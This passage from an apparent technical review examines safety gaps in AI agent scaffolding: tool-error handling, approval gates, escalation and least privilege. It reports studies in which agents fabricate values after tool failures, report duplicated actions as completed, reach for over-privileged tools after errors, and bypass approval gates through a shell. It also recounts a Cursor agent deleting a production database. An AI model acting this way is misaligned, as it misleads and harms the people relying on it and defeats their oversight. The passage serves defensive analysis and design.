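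Waiting worked much less well than keys. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that waited up to an hour before checking produced no duplicates and left nothing missing in 84% of runs, and took about 50 minutes per run. Keys achieved the same result in 92% of runs and took about a minute.

The share of correct runs fell from 72% to 50% when a layer below the model automatically retried every timed-out call, as many client libraries do by default. The timeout was never reported to the model, so it could not check what had happened. This is a good reason for analysts to read the settings of client libraries as well as the agent's own code.

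### What developers report

Two large studies of bug reports give a rough idea of how common such faults are. Neither has a category for tool errors, so the shares below are for related categories.

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,268 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums about agents built with seven frameworks or custom code. On Stack Overflow, missing control flow, such as an absent condition or function call, caused 8.7% of the bugs, and incorrect control flow caused 14.4%. On GitHub, the shares were 6.5% and 34.4%. Crashes were the most common effect, at 61% on Stack Overflow and 47% on GitHub. Silent failures, in which the agent fails without recording it, made up only 1.6% on Stack Overflow and 5.6% on GitHub.

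People assigned those labels, but the researchers also built an agent, BugReAct, to assign them automatically for about a cent per post. On the Hugging Face posts, its labels matched a person's in 39% of cases when it had only the question, and in 59% when it also had the replies that contained the solution. Both rates are too low for it to replace human labeling.

Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, studied 409 fixed bugs in the frameworks themselves: AutoGen, LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and SmolAgents. The shares most relevant here are:

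| Bugs in frameworks | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: the code doesn't cover a case | 51 | 12.5% |
| Cause: the code doesn't check a precondition | 17 | 4.2% |
| Symptom: crash or error | 222 | 54.3% |
| Symptom: steps run in the wrong order, stop early or go missing | 20 | 4.9% |
| Symptom: the framework ignores the user's configuration | 14 | 3.4% |

The two causes account for a sixth of the bugs, but many of those bugs have nothing to do with tool errors. One "missing case", for instance, was a lack of support for PowerShell code. Tool calls do seem to be a weak point, though. They triggered 24 of the 101 bugs that were set off by a specific operation, more than any other kind of operation did.

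Ignored configuration is rare, but it can mislead static analysis. In one LangChain bug, a setting for the number of GPUs had no effect, and the work ran on the CPU without any warning. If a framework ignores a timeout or retry limit in the same way, an analyst who reads the configuration will record a safeguard that doesn't exist. Any check that relies on the workflow graph has a similar problem when the framework runs steps in the wrong order.

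Both studies probably undercount silent errors. Developers ask for help when they see a crash, but they may never find out that their agent discarded an error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of fixed bugs leaves out silent and unreported failures.

### What happens when researchers break the tools

Fault injection avoids this bias because the researcher causes the error and therefore knows it happened. The method requires running the agent, so it complements static analysis.

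Iannillo and colleagues built a layer between an agent and its MCP tools that corrupts, delays or blocks the tools' responses. To choose a realistic mixture of faults, they classified 57,240 discussions from public MCP projects. These contained 14,829 reports of failures, of which 70% were explicit errors. They ran 25 tasks with two open models and three agent designs. When the layer injected faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10, although more than 90% of the runs still finished and produced an answer.

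That drop overstates how badly the agents behaved. About 91% of the faults in the mixture were permanent, so in many runs no agent could have obtained the data. The scoring also penalized agents for honestly reporting a failure. One agent scored zero after explaining that its map search was unavailable and offering another approach.

After a tool fault, the agents switched to a different tool in 57% of cases, called the same tool again in 21%, and stopped using tools in 22%. In the reasoning that the researchers examined, the agents never distinguished permanent errors from temporary ones. An agent usually guessed that it had formatted the request wrongly and tried a small variation. In one run, it did this 12 times in a row.

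Agents cope much worse with bad data from tools than with explicit errors. *AgentCheck* (2026) injected twelve types of fault into five agent setups, ten runs each. The agents passed 92% of the runs in which a tool failed to execute properly, but only 48% of those in which a tool returned poor data.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on requests for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool fail every time. When the tool's response had the status "error", the model never gave a dishonest answer under the standard prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, the model often invented a value, presented the unusable one as the answer, or gave a false reason for refusing. Dishonest answers were most common, at 45%, when the tool's response contained "[REDACTED]" in place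 of the value.

This result suggests two checks an analyst can make by reading the scaffolding. The first is whether the code around a tool turns empty, redacted or malformed results into explicit errors. The second is whether the prompt tells the model what to do when a tool fails. None of the nine framework prompts that Sethi and colleagues read did this. When they required the model to begin its answer by stating whether the retrieval had succeeded, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

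Agents still have difficulty with partial results. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents repeated the faulty call in only 55 of 609 runs in which a tool returned incomplete data. The incomplete data looked plausible, so the agents had little reason to suspect a problem.

An agent that recovers in such tests may have noticed the error, or it may just have come across the right value. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same result, even though a later tool call revealed the correct value in only one of them.

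### Can a capable model replace the handlers?

Some developers may reasonably ask why they should write handlers at all, since a capable model can read an error message, work out what went wrong and try something else, even when nobody foresaw the error. *SHIELDA* (2025) catalogs exceptions in agent workflows, from ambiguous goals to unavailable tools, and a developer could hardly write a good handler for each.

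There is evidence for this view. In Li's experiment, the six frontier models repeated an action after a lost reply in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. Two weaker models repeated the action in 18%. When a request had clearly not gone through, agents completed the task in 99% of runs. The results of *AgentCheck* and of Sethi and colleagues also support this view for errors that the model can see.

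I find Iannillo and colleagues' counterargument weak. Under faults, their 120-billion-parameter model kept no greater share of its normal score than their 20-billion-parameter model. But both models come from one family, they performed about equally well without faults, and the uncertainty is wide, so the result provides little evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

A model can only respond to information that reaches it. Exceptions that end the program or that a handler discards never reach the model, and neither do retries in a layer below it. Six frontier models duplicated an action in 56% of runs when it was still in progress at the timeout, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice, since there was no error to read.

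Capability still helps somewhat when an action is still in progress. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of these actions, while the other frontier models duplicated 46% to 72%. A model can avoid the duplicate by leaving the action alone and reporting that the outcome is uncertain, but none did this reliably. Well-meant scaffolding can even make models less likely to do this. Li added a safety layer with the promise of a check before any repeat, but the check couldn't detect actions in progress either. With the layer, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help less often and duplicated 71% of these actions, up from 50%.

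The developer also cannot rely on the agent to disclose a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with one, the agent reported the task as completed.

The model can therefore decide much of what to do after a clear error, such as whether to rephrase a search or try another source. The code still has to deliver the error intact, attach the key, and keep track of actions whose outcome is unknown. These tasks need no judgment, and an analyst can check for most of them before the agent runs.

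## Missing approval gates and escalation paths

When a payment service never confirms a refund, the agent needs a person to find out what happened. Some actions need a person even earlier, because nobody can undo them. Scaffolding can involve people in four ways:

- An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts.
- An escalation path lets an agent that is stuck or unsure hand the case to a person.
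- A stop control lets a person interrupt the agent or take over its work.
- A notice after the fact tells a person what the agent has done.

An agent can have some of these and lack the others. Suppose the shop's agent asks the owner before paying refunds (a gate) and emails her a list of them every evening (a notice). But if a customer with two open orders writes "please change the address", the agent can't ask anyone which order to change, so it has to guess. If it starts promising impossible delivery dates, the owner can only stop it by shutting down the server.

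A stop control can't replace an approval gate when the action is fast. The Cursor agent that deleted a production database took only seconds. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which examines 22 agent systems, points out that a stop control also has to deal with actions already in progress. Some of these systems require the user to watch during sensitive work, but the user may not be paying attention.

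### Testing whether a gate covers every route

A gate protects an action only if no route leads around it. Xavier and colleagues include this property in Agentproof as an optional check. If S is the set of sensitive tools and H the set of human steps, the property is:

every path from v₀ to a step that uses a tool in S passes through a step in H

To test whether the agent can reach a sensitive tool without passing through a human step, the analyzer deletes the human steps and their edges, then searches forward from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, the analyzer reports the route as the witness path. If it doesn't, every route to the tool passes through a human step.

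Suppose the shop's owner wants to approve every refund. The developer builds this, and later adds a shortcut for lost parcels:

```
start --> classify --> router --> draft reply --> send reply --> end
                         |
                         +--> check claim --> ask owner --> issue refund
                         |                                       ^
                         +--> lost parcel -----------------------+

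(issue refund leads on to send reply; if the owner refuses,
 ask owner leads to draft reply)
```

After deleting "ask owner", the analyzer can still reach "issue refund" through "start", "classify", "router" and "lost parcel". The developer can fix this by connecting "lost parcel" to "ask owner" instead of directly to "issue refund". When the analyzer repeats the test, it reaches every remaining step except "issue refund", so the check passes.

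The property requires a human step on the path but not the person's approval, so the check would pass even if the workflow paid the refund after the owner refused. A stricter test deletes only the edges that the workflow follows after a "yes" and checks that the refund can no longer be reached. Frameworks have also mishandled the human step. In one bug report that Chen and colleagues cite, a paused sub-agent in LangChain's deepagents library resumed correctly if the person approved the action, but failed if the person edited or rejected it. In another, the JavaScript version of LangGraph did not wait for the person's answer at the second pause.

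One approval can also cover more than the owner intended. If the workflow can return to the refund step without asking again, a single "yes" permits any number of refunds. The analyzer can find such loops by running the same search from the steps that follow the refund.

Approval thresholds cause false alarms. If the owner wants to approve only refunds above $50, smaller refunds don't need her approval, but the test flags them because it doesn't track amounts. The developer can split the refund tool into one for small refunds, with the $50 limit enforced in its code, and one for larger refunds, and put only the second in S. The limit should apply to the total refunded for each order, because otherwise the agent could pay $200 as five refunds of $40.

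Someone also has to decide which tools are sensitive. Xavier and colleagues took some of their policies from outside rules. Their human check on payments is based on the article of the EU's data protection law that covers automated decisions (GDPR Article 22), and their approval requirement for software deployments is based on SOC 2, an auditing standard.

### Reaching a person from every failure

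For escalation, the matching property is that a human step can be reached from every failure or low-confidence state. If F is the set of these states, then

F ∩ Reach(v₀) ⊆ RevReach(H)

The analyzer follows edges backward from the human steps and reports every reachable state in F that this search doesn't reach. Suppose that when an order lookup fails, the shop's workflow sends the customer an apology and ends. Agentproof's reverse-reachability check passes, because that branch reaches an exit. But no path leads from the failure to the owner, so nobody at the shop learns that a customer needs help.

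This property is weaker than the gate property, because one path to a person is enough and the agent may never take it. For failures that the agent can't resolve, a developer may want every path to involve a person. To check this with the deletion test, the analyzer deletes the human steps and looks for a route from the failure to the end.

Low confidence is harder to find in code than failure. If the shop's classifier must answer "question", "complaint" or "refund", the model has no way to report that it is unsure. An analyst can check whether the permitted answers include "unsure" and where that answer leads. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a command that lets an agent abstain and give a reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies. The system then escalates the case to the appropriate person or group. The command helps only when the model detects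 its own uncertainty.

In a free-loop agent, the escalation path may depend on a counter. In Claude Code's "auto mode", another model decides whether an action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and asks the user what to do after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. These limits don't depend on the agent recognizing that it is stuck. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it can't ask anyone, so it ends the process, which prevents further harm but leaves the task unfinished.

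### What Agentproof and APSIS check

| Property | Agentproof | APSIS |
|---|---|---|
| The workflow contains a human step | yes | no |
| Every path to a sensitive tool passes a human step | optional | no general rule |
| Every failure has a path to a person | no | no |
| Pauses for a person come at a sensible point | no | yes |

Agentproof found that 10 of 18 workflows lacked a gate, using the weakest of these checks, which only looks for a human step somewhere in the workflow. The shop's faulty graph would pass this check because it contains an "ask owner" step. The other eight workflows may therefore also have unguarded routes to sensitive tools.

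Many of the ten alarms are debatable too. Xavier and colleagues report one false positive and a precision of 0.75, which excludes debatable cases. This implies that the other nine alarms were three clear faults and six debatable cases.

Agentproof also has difficulty identifying steps that involve a person. In LangGraph workflows, it looks for the word "human" in a step's name. If the shop's developer calls the approval step "ask_owner", Agentproof classifies it as a model call and reports a missing gate. More dangerously, it could classify "humanize_reply", a step in which a model makes a draft sound friendlier, as a human step and miss an unguarded route. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's own markers for pauses instead. They consider explicit labels from the developer the most reliable method, but developers would have to adopt them.

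APSIS has a detector for misplaced interrupts, which are pauses for human input. Its main rule flags two human steps in a row with no router between them, because the workflow always requires both approvals even if the second should depend on the first. Another rule flags a pause that the workflow can reach before any agent has produced something to approve. Neither rule flags a workflow with no human step. APSIS's precision is 89% for the category that contains this detector, but that category also includes coordinators that hold tools, so we don't know how well the interrupt detector performs alone.

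In the open-source project OpenAIWorkshop, APSIS found a workflow that returned its final revision without passing it to the reviewer. The maintainers have fixed it. The shop's review loop could have the same fault if the code sent out the last draft when the loop reached its three-round limit. The analyzer can find such faults with the deletion test by deleting the reviewing step and checking whether a revised draft can still reach the end.

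### Human steps that pass the check and still fail

**The agent has another way to do the same thing.** Suppose the shop's developer puts a gate on the refund tool but also gives the agent a shell. If the payment key is on the same machine, the agent can send a refund request directly to the payment service. The deletion test passes because S contains the refund tool but not the shell. The agent might do this without bad intent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives when someone denies a request.

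*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the code an agent has written and pauses for approval if the code calls a sensitive tool. This ties approval to the tools the agent calls, wherever the calls occur. But a scan for tool names could miss a payment request that the code builds itself.

It is safer to put the gate where the action takes effect. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that merges code changes. If the agent holds the merge credential, it can call the code host directly and skip the approval. A separate component should therefore hold the credential and check for approval before merging. An analyst can apply the same principle by adding to S every tool that can use the payment key, including the shell.

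User settings can also let an agent bypass an approval gate after release. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in effect allows almost any command.

**The reviewer sees too little to judge.** *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports in which agents damaged files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. Prompts typically showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

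An analyst can read the code that builds the approval prompt and list what the owner will see. For a refund, the prompt should show the amount, the recipient and the original order, all taken from the shop's records. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) warns against relying on the agent's own explanation, because someone who has manipulated the agent also controls that text. The code should also pay exactly the refund shown to the owner, so that the agent can't change the amount after she approves it.

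**Nobody receives the escalation.** The shop's agent might send difficult cases to a mailbox that nobody has opened since an employee left. The workflow graph contains a human step, so the escalation property still holds. APSIS would also miss this problem, because it treats a pause for a person as a valid ending whether or not anyone answers.

The scaffolding should therefore name a recipient, set a time limit and specify what happens when the time runs out. An analyst can check for all of these, although someone still has to confirm that the recipient exists. In CHAP, an agent can ask a question with a default answer that applies if nobody responds in time. The default needs as much care as the question, and for a payment it should be "don't pay".

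A message that arrives may still omit something important. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) graded the tickets that programming agents wrote when an obstacle blocked them. The recipient could act immediately on 74.1% of the tickets, and the rest needed clarification. The agents almost always described the obstacle, what they needed and when they could resume, but 35.7% of the tickets gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done. A form with required fields for finished work, unfinished work and test results would probably help, and an analyst can check whether the scaffolding has one.

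### Do people catch dangerous requests?

Several 2026 papers cite a 93% approval rate as evidence that people approve too readily. Parkinson and colleagues, for example, attribute the figure to "one vendor", citing Anthropic's March 2026 post introducing auto mode. In that post, Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but gives no sample size, period or breakdown by type of action. By August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

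A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If only 3% of requests deserve a refusal, a perfectly careful person will also approve 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they don't approve everything. They may pay more attention to plans, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another design.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

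The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. But the drop during long sessions fits other evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The code changes stayed about the same size, and the approval rate for human-written code fell in the same projects. Some reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, but practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts.

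More gates can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a reviewer who tires, though it did not test people. An analyst can estimate how many prompts a run will produce by looking for gates inside loops. If the shop's agent clears 3,000 old emails and asks before each deletion, the owner will probably stop reading the prompts. It would be better for the owner to approve the complete list once and have a way to restore deleted messages.

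*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting the agent may work well for edits that users can reverse, but it won't help with a payment that goes through before they notice it.

Auto mode is not an approval gate in the sense used here, because no person consents to the action. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

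### When review improves the result

Ordinary logs are a poor guide to where review helps. If people mostly review calls that look risky, runs with more reviews may fail more often even when each review is useful. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoided this bias by deciding at random, before each tool call, whether a reviewer would examine it. The effect of reviewing a call with history h is

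b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | h]

where Y(1) is the final result if the reviewer examines this call and Y(0) the result if it runs directly. In the main analysis, later calls continue to get a review at random. One run can therefore provide evidence about many different calls.

The reviewer was an AI model, GPT-6 Luna. It could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. One of the tests, τ-bench Retail, resembles the shop because its agent handles orders for simulated customers. The researchers collected 2,280 runs for each of two small agents.

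Review made GPT-5 nano more likely to complete the task when the agent was identifying a customer, reading an order, canceling an order or changing an order's items. For catalog searches and changes of payment method, the results were compatible with no effect. For Claude Haiku 5.5, review had almost no effect on average across calls that read data, but it helped when the agent read account details.

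The researchers also tested nine rules that each sent one group of calls to the reviewer, such as all requests for order details. All nine improved GPT-5 nano's results compared with no review. In a second benchmark that simulates a phone, reviewing calls to one tool that builds timestamps raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points. The estimated gain from reviewing the whole group of time and calculation tools was only 1.8 points, which is compatible with no effect.

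A developer who puts gates only on payments and deletions may miss another useful place for a check, the step where the agent identifies the customer. A mistake there can make every later step wrong. This check could be automatic, so the owner could focus on reviewing the refund.

The details may not carry over to other agents. Sawarni and colleagues tested small models and did not correct for the large number of comparisons. A human reviewer might also be slower, more tired or better informed than GPT-6 Luna. The researchers measured whether the agent completed its task, not whether rare but serious harm was prevented. A gate on large refunds could be worthwhile even if it never raises the average success rate, if the owner reads the requests and catches the one that would have emptied the account.

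## Permissions wider than the task needs

An approval gate protects only the tools behind it. If an agent has a shell and the payment key, it can make payments without going through the gate. To find ways around a gate, an analyst has to work out everything the agent's credentials allow, including operations the developer never meant to offer.

### From the agent to the data

A permission graph links agents to tools, tools to credentials, and credentials to the operations and data they open. Part of the shop's graph looks like this:

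```
email agent --> order lookup --> database login --> read orders
     |                                          +-> delete orders
     |
     +--------> refund tool ---> payment key -----> issue refund
     |                               ^          +-> transfer money
     +--------> shell ---------------+
```

The payment key can transfer money out of the shop's account, but the refund tool contains no code for transfers. The shell can send any request, so through it the agent can use everything the key allows. If O(t) is the set of operations that tool t can carry out and O(c) the set that credential c permits, the agent's authority is

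A = the union of O(t) ∩ O(c), over every tool t and every credential c that t can use

Parkinson and colleagues call this the agent's effective authority, and they calculate it more cautiously. They assume that a tool server may become malicious and use everything its credentials permit, which amounts to replacing O(t) ∩ O(c) with O(c). That makes sense for a tool that somebody else runs, but an analyst can read a short refund function in the shop's own code to see what it does.

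It helps to keep three sets of permissions apart:

- Granted permissions are those the agent's credentials allow.
- Needed permissions are those its tasks require.
- Used permissions are those it exercises in practice.

An agent can have far more permissions than its task needs. Parkinson and colleagues describe a programming agent that has to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but an older type of GitHub token gives the agent about 40, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. They also cite a vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows.

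The permissions an agent uses are a poor guide to the ones it needs, though. The shop's agent may go a year without canceling an order and still need permission to cancel one, and it may use other permissions it doesn't need.

### Checking for least privilege

The principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, states that a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. An analyst can check this before release:

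1. List the operations that each task or workflow step requires.
2. Follow the permission graph from the agent and collect every operation it can reach.
3. Report each reachable operation that is not on the list, with the path that leads to it.

For the shop, the third step reports a path from the email agent to "transfer money" through the shell and the payment key. The developer can break this path by removing the shell or moving the key to a machine that the shell can't reach.

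Finding excess permissions is easy once someone has listed what the agent needs, but writing that list is harder. If a developer copies it from the existing permissions, the check will never find any excess. In a fixed workflow, each step can have its own short list and its own credential. A free-loop agent needs one list that covers all its tasks, so it can pass the check and still hold far more authority than the current message requires. For example, an agent needs only one database read to answer a question about a delivery date, but it may also be able to issue refunds.

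### Two agents that are harmless alone

Suppose the shop adds two agents. The records agent reads customer records and writes a weekly summary to a shared folder. The newsletter agent reads that folder and emails subscribers.

```
customer records --> records agent --> shared folder

|

v
      any address <-------------- newsletter agent
```

| | Reads private records | Sends data outside |
|---|---|---|
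| Records agent | yes | no |
| Newsletter agent | no | yes |
| Both, through the folder | yes | yes |

If one agent reads private records and another emails a newsletter, each satisfies a rule that no agent may do both. Yet if the records agent copies a customer's address into a summary that the newsletter agent reads, the newsletter agent can send it to anyone. To detect this, the analyzer has to add an edge wherever one agent can write something that another can read, then apply the rule to the combined permissions of the agents along each path. The developer could break the path by having ordinary code produce the summary, with sales totals and no free text.

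*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a graph of who holds authority from a graph of where information can flow. The leak shows up only when an analyst combines the two graphs. The paper reviews 89 sources and lists limits on combined authority as one of the main unsolved problems.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a method for this problem. It arranges a company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments, and measures how far apart two actions are:

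d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the resources' sensitivity. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1, so the distance between sensitive resources in the two departments is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Resources in Operations and in the Corporate division share only the company, so the distance between them is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

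The method then draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write to something that V reads and the greatest distance between anything U writes and anything V reads is at least a threshold θ. If two agents can talk directly, each can influence the other, because even a reply may carry instructions. The distance then covers all the actions of both agents. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

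A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No two actions within an agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a fixed budget.
- Someone has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No two agents could collude. The test flags a pair if one approves the other's access and either can influence the other. It also flags connected agents whose combined reach spans areas that company policy keeps separate.

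In Parisel's example, the budget is 0.5. One agent, which writes audit evidence in Operations and reads legal files in Corporate, exceeds it without any contact with other agents. In another case, an agent that requests a release also writes the evidence a second agent uses to approve it. A review of individual permissions could easily miss this, because neither agent holds an unusual permission.

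However, the method can miss the shop's leak. The records agent writes only to the shared folder and the newsletter agent reads only from it, so the distance between them is zero and no arrow appears at any threshold above zero. The formula for shared resources ignores the dangerous actions, which are the records agent reading customer records and the newsletter agent sending outside email. Setting θ to zero would add the arrow, and the collusion test would then flag the pair if policy separates customer records from outside email. But every shared file would also produce an arrow, and someone would have to approve each one. It seems better to count all of both agents' actions, as the method already does for direct communication.

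Parisel gives a worked example but doesn't test the method on deployed systems, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise. The result also depends on the threshold, budget, sensitivity labels and separated areas that the company chooses.

### When there is no smallest set

Least privilege seems to imply that each task has one smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026) tested this in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using Microsoft's and Google's tables of the operations each permission allows. The Microsoft tables cover Graph, the interface programs use to access email, files and user accounts in Microsoft's business software.

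Xu treats a task T as a set of operations. A set of permissions F is sufficient if the operations it allows, A(F), include all of T. A sufficient set F is minimal if no other sufficient set allows only a proper subset of A(F). A task has no unique minimum if two minimal sets each allow something the other does not.

This was true of 29.8% to 33.3% of the Microsoft Graph tasks, depending on how the program logs in, and of 3.2% of the Google tasks. Reading the details of a project in Google's BigQuery database service is one example. Either of two permissions is enough:

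| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

The choice depends on whether the owner is more worried about leaks or damage. Xu inferred whether an operation changes something mainly from its type of web request, which may be why a read-only permission appears to include 61 operations that change something.

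Microsoft rates its permissions by privilege from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't distinguish between competing permissions. In the two login modes with enough data, 67.4% and 74.4% of competing pairs had the same rating. For example, two permissions that let a program manage the access users have granted to apps are both rated 4, though one reaches 355 operations and the other 11.

The percentages describe tasks that Xu generated from the structure of the tables, such as all the operations on one type of resource, so real agents may face such choices more or less often. A few permissions also account for many of the cases. The 147 affected tasks in one Microsoft mode involved 51 distinct choices.

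An automatic checker can still prove that a set of permissions is too large by finding a sufficient set that allows strictly less. This proof is reliable if the provider's table and the list of needs are right. When several minimal sets remain, the checker can't choose between them without a rule from the owner, such as "prefer fewer write operations". It should show all the options to the person who approves the permissions, with counts like those above. Reporting only that a set is minimal could be misleading, since in 17% to 28% of the distinct choices, the largest minimal set allowed more than ten times as many operations as the smallest.

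Language models benefit from seeing these counts too. When Xu asked six frontier models to choose between minimal sets, they chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time if they saw only the names, and 79.9% if they also saw the number of operations. In a harder test that mixed in unnecessarily large sets, the models chose a minimal one in 99.0% of decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, they passed over an option that was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on one. A checker can remove the inferior options before anyone chooses.

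Checking permissions one step at a time usually produces a minimal set for the whole workflow. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's services, taking the narrowest sufficient permission at each step, and at least 98.8% ended with a minimal set.

### Agents use what they are given

Excess permissions matter more when agents change things than when they mostly read data. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and found that the share of usage going to tools that change something, such as by editing files or sending email, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

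"Usage" here means downloads. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 tool servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The figures therefore show what developers install rather than what agents do. Only 36% of all published tools change anything. The growth in downloads came mainly from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. In a permission graph, such a tool resembles the shell because it can use any account the browser or computer is logged in to.

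*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks for testing whether agents use more power than they need. Each task comes with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three have ordinary privileges, and three have wider access or bypass a safeguard. In one task, the agent has to record an employee's new manager, either through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the company's database.

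The ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool while it still has an ordinary one to try. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

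Tool failures made agents much more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The tool errors discussed earlier therefore make excess permissions riskier. An agent may behave well for months with a credential it doesn't need, then use it when a service fails.

Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop them from using tools with more privilege than the task needed. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the share of its runs that were over-privileged fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In a second model, that share rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Recognizing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing a suitable tool, since a harmless request, such as updating an employee's manager, can still be carried out with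 too much privilege. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's over-privileged share to 27.0%.

The benchmark probably overstates how often this happens in normal work, because the ordinary tools always fail at first and half the available tools are too powerful. It is better evidence of what an agent may do when it meets an obstacle and has access to a stronger tool.

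An agent may also choose a more powerful tool than it needs because nobody has told it which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 tasks in October 2026 with eight models. In some runs, they added a note to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 8/10". In others, they told the agent to use the least privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure, or they combined the note and the instruction. As a control, they added an irrelevant note about response times. In their version of the tasks, an ordinary tool failed on the first call and worked on the second, so no agent needed a powerful one.

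The note reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. That largest drop occurred in Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant note | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege note | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
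| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Note and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The second column of results shows that the note mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, although the first column makes it look very effective. The agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool. ToolPrivBench's measure does not count these cases. The instruction helped more, probably because it told the agent to retry.

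The effects varied between models. With only the instruction, GPT-5.2 finished 68.9% of tasks without using a powerful tool, slightly more than with both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool under any condition, but it finished only a fifth of the tasks when given nothing extra. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure.

An analyst can check whether tool descriptions state how powerful each tool is, and developers can easily add this information. But even with it and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks that never required one. Removing the tool, or the credential it needs, prevents such use however the model behaves.

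### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, the Cursor agent mentioned earlier deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, after finding a credential it was never meant to use. The database held live customer data. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gave the hosting company Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

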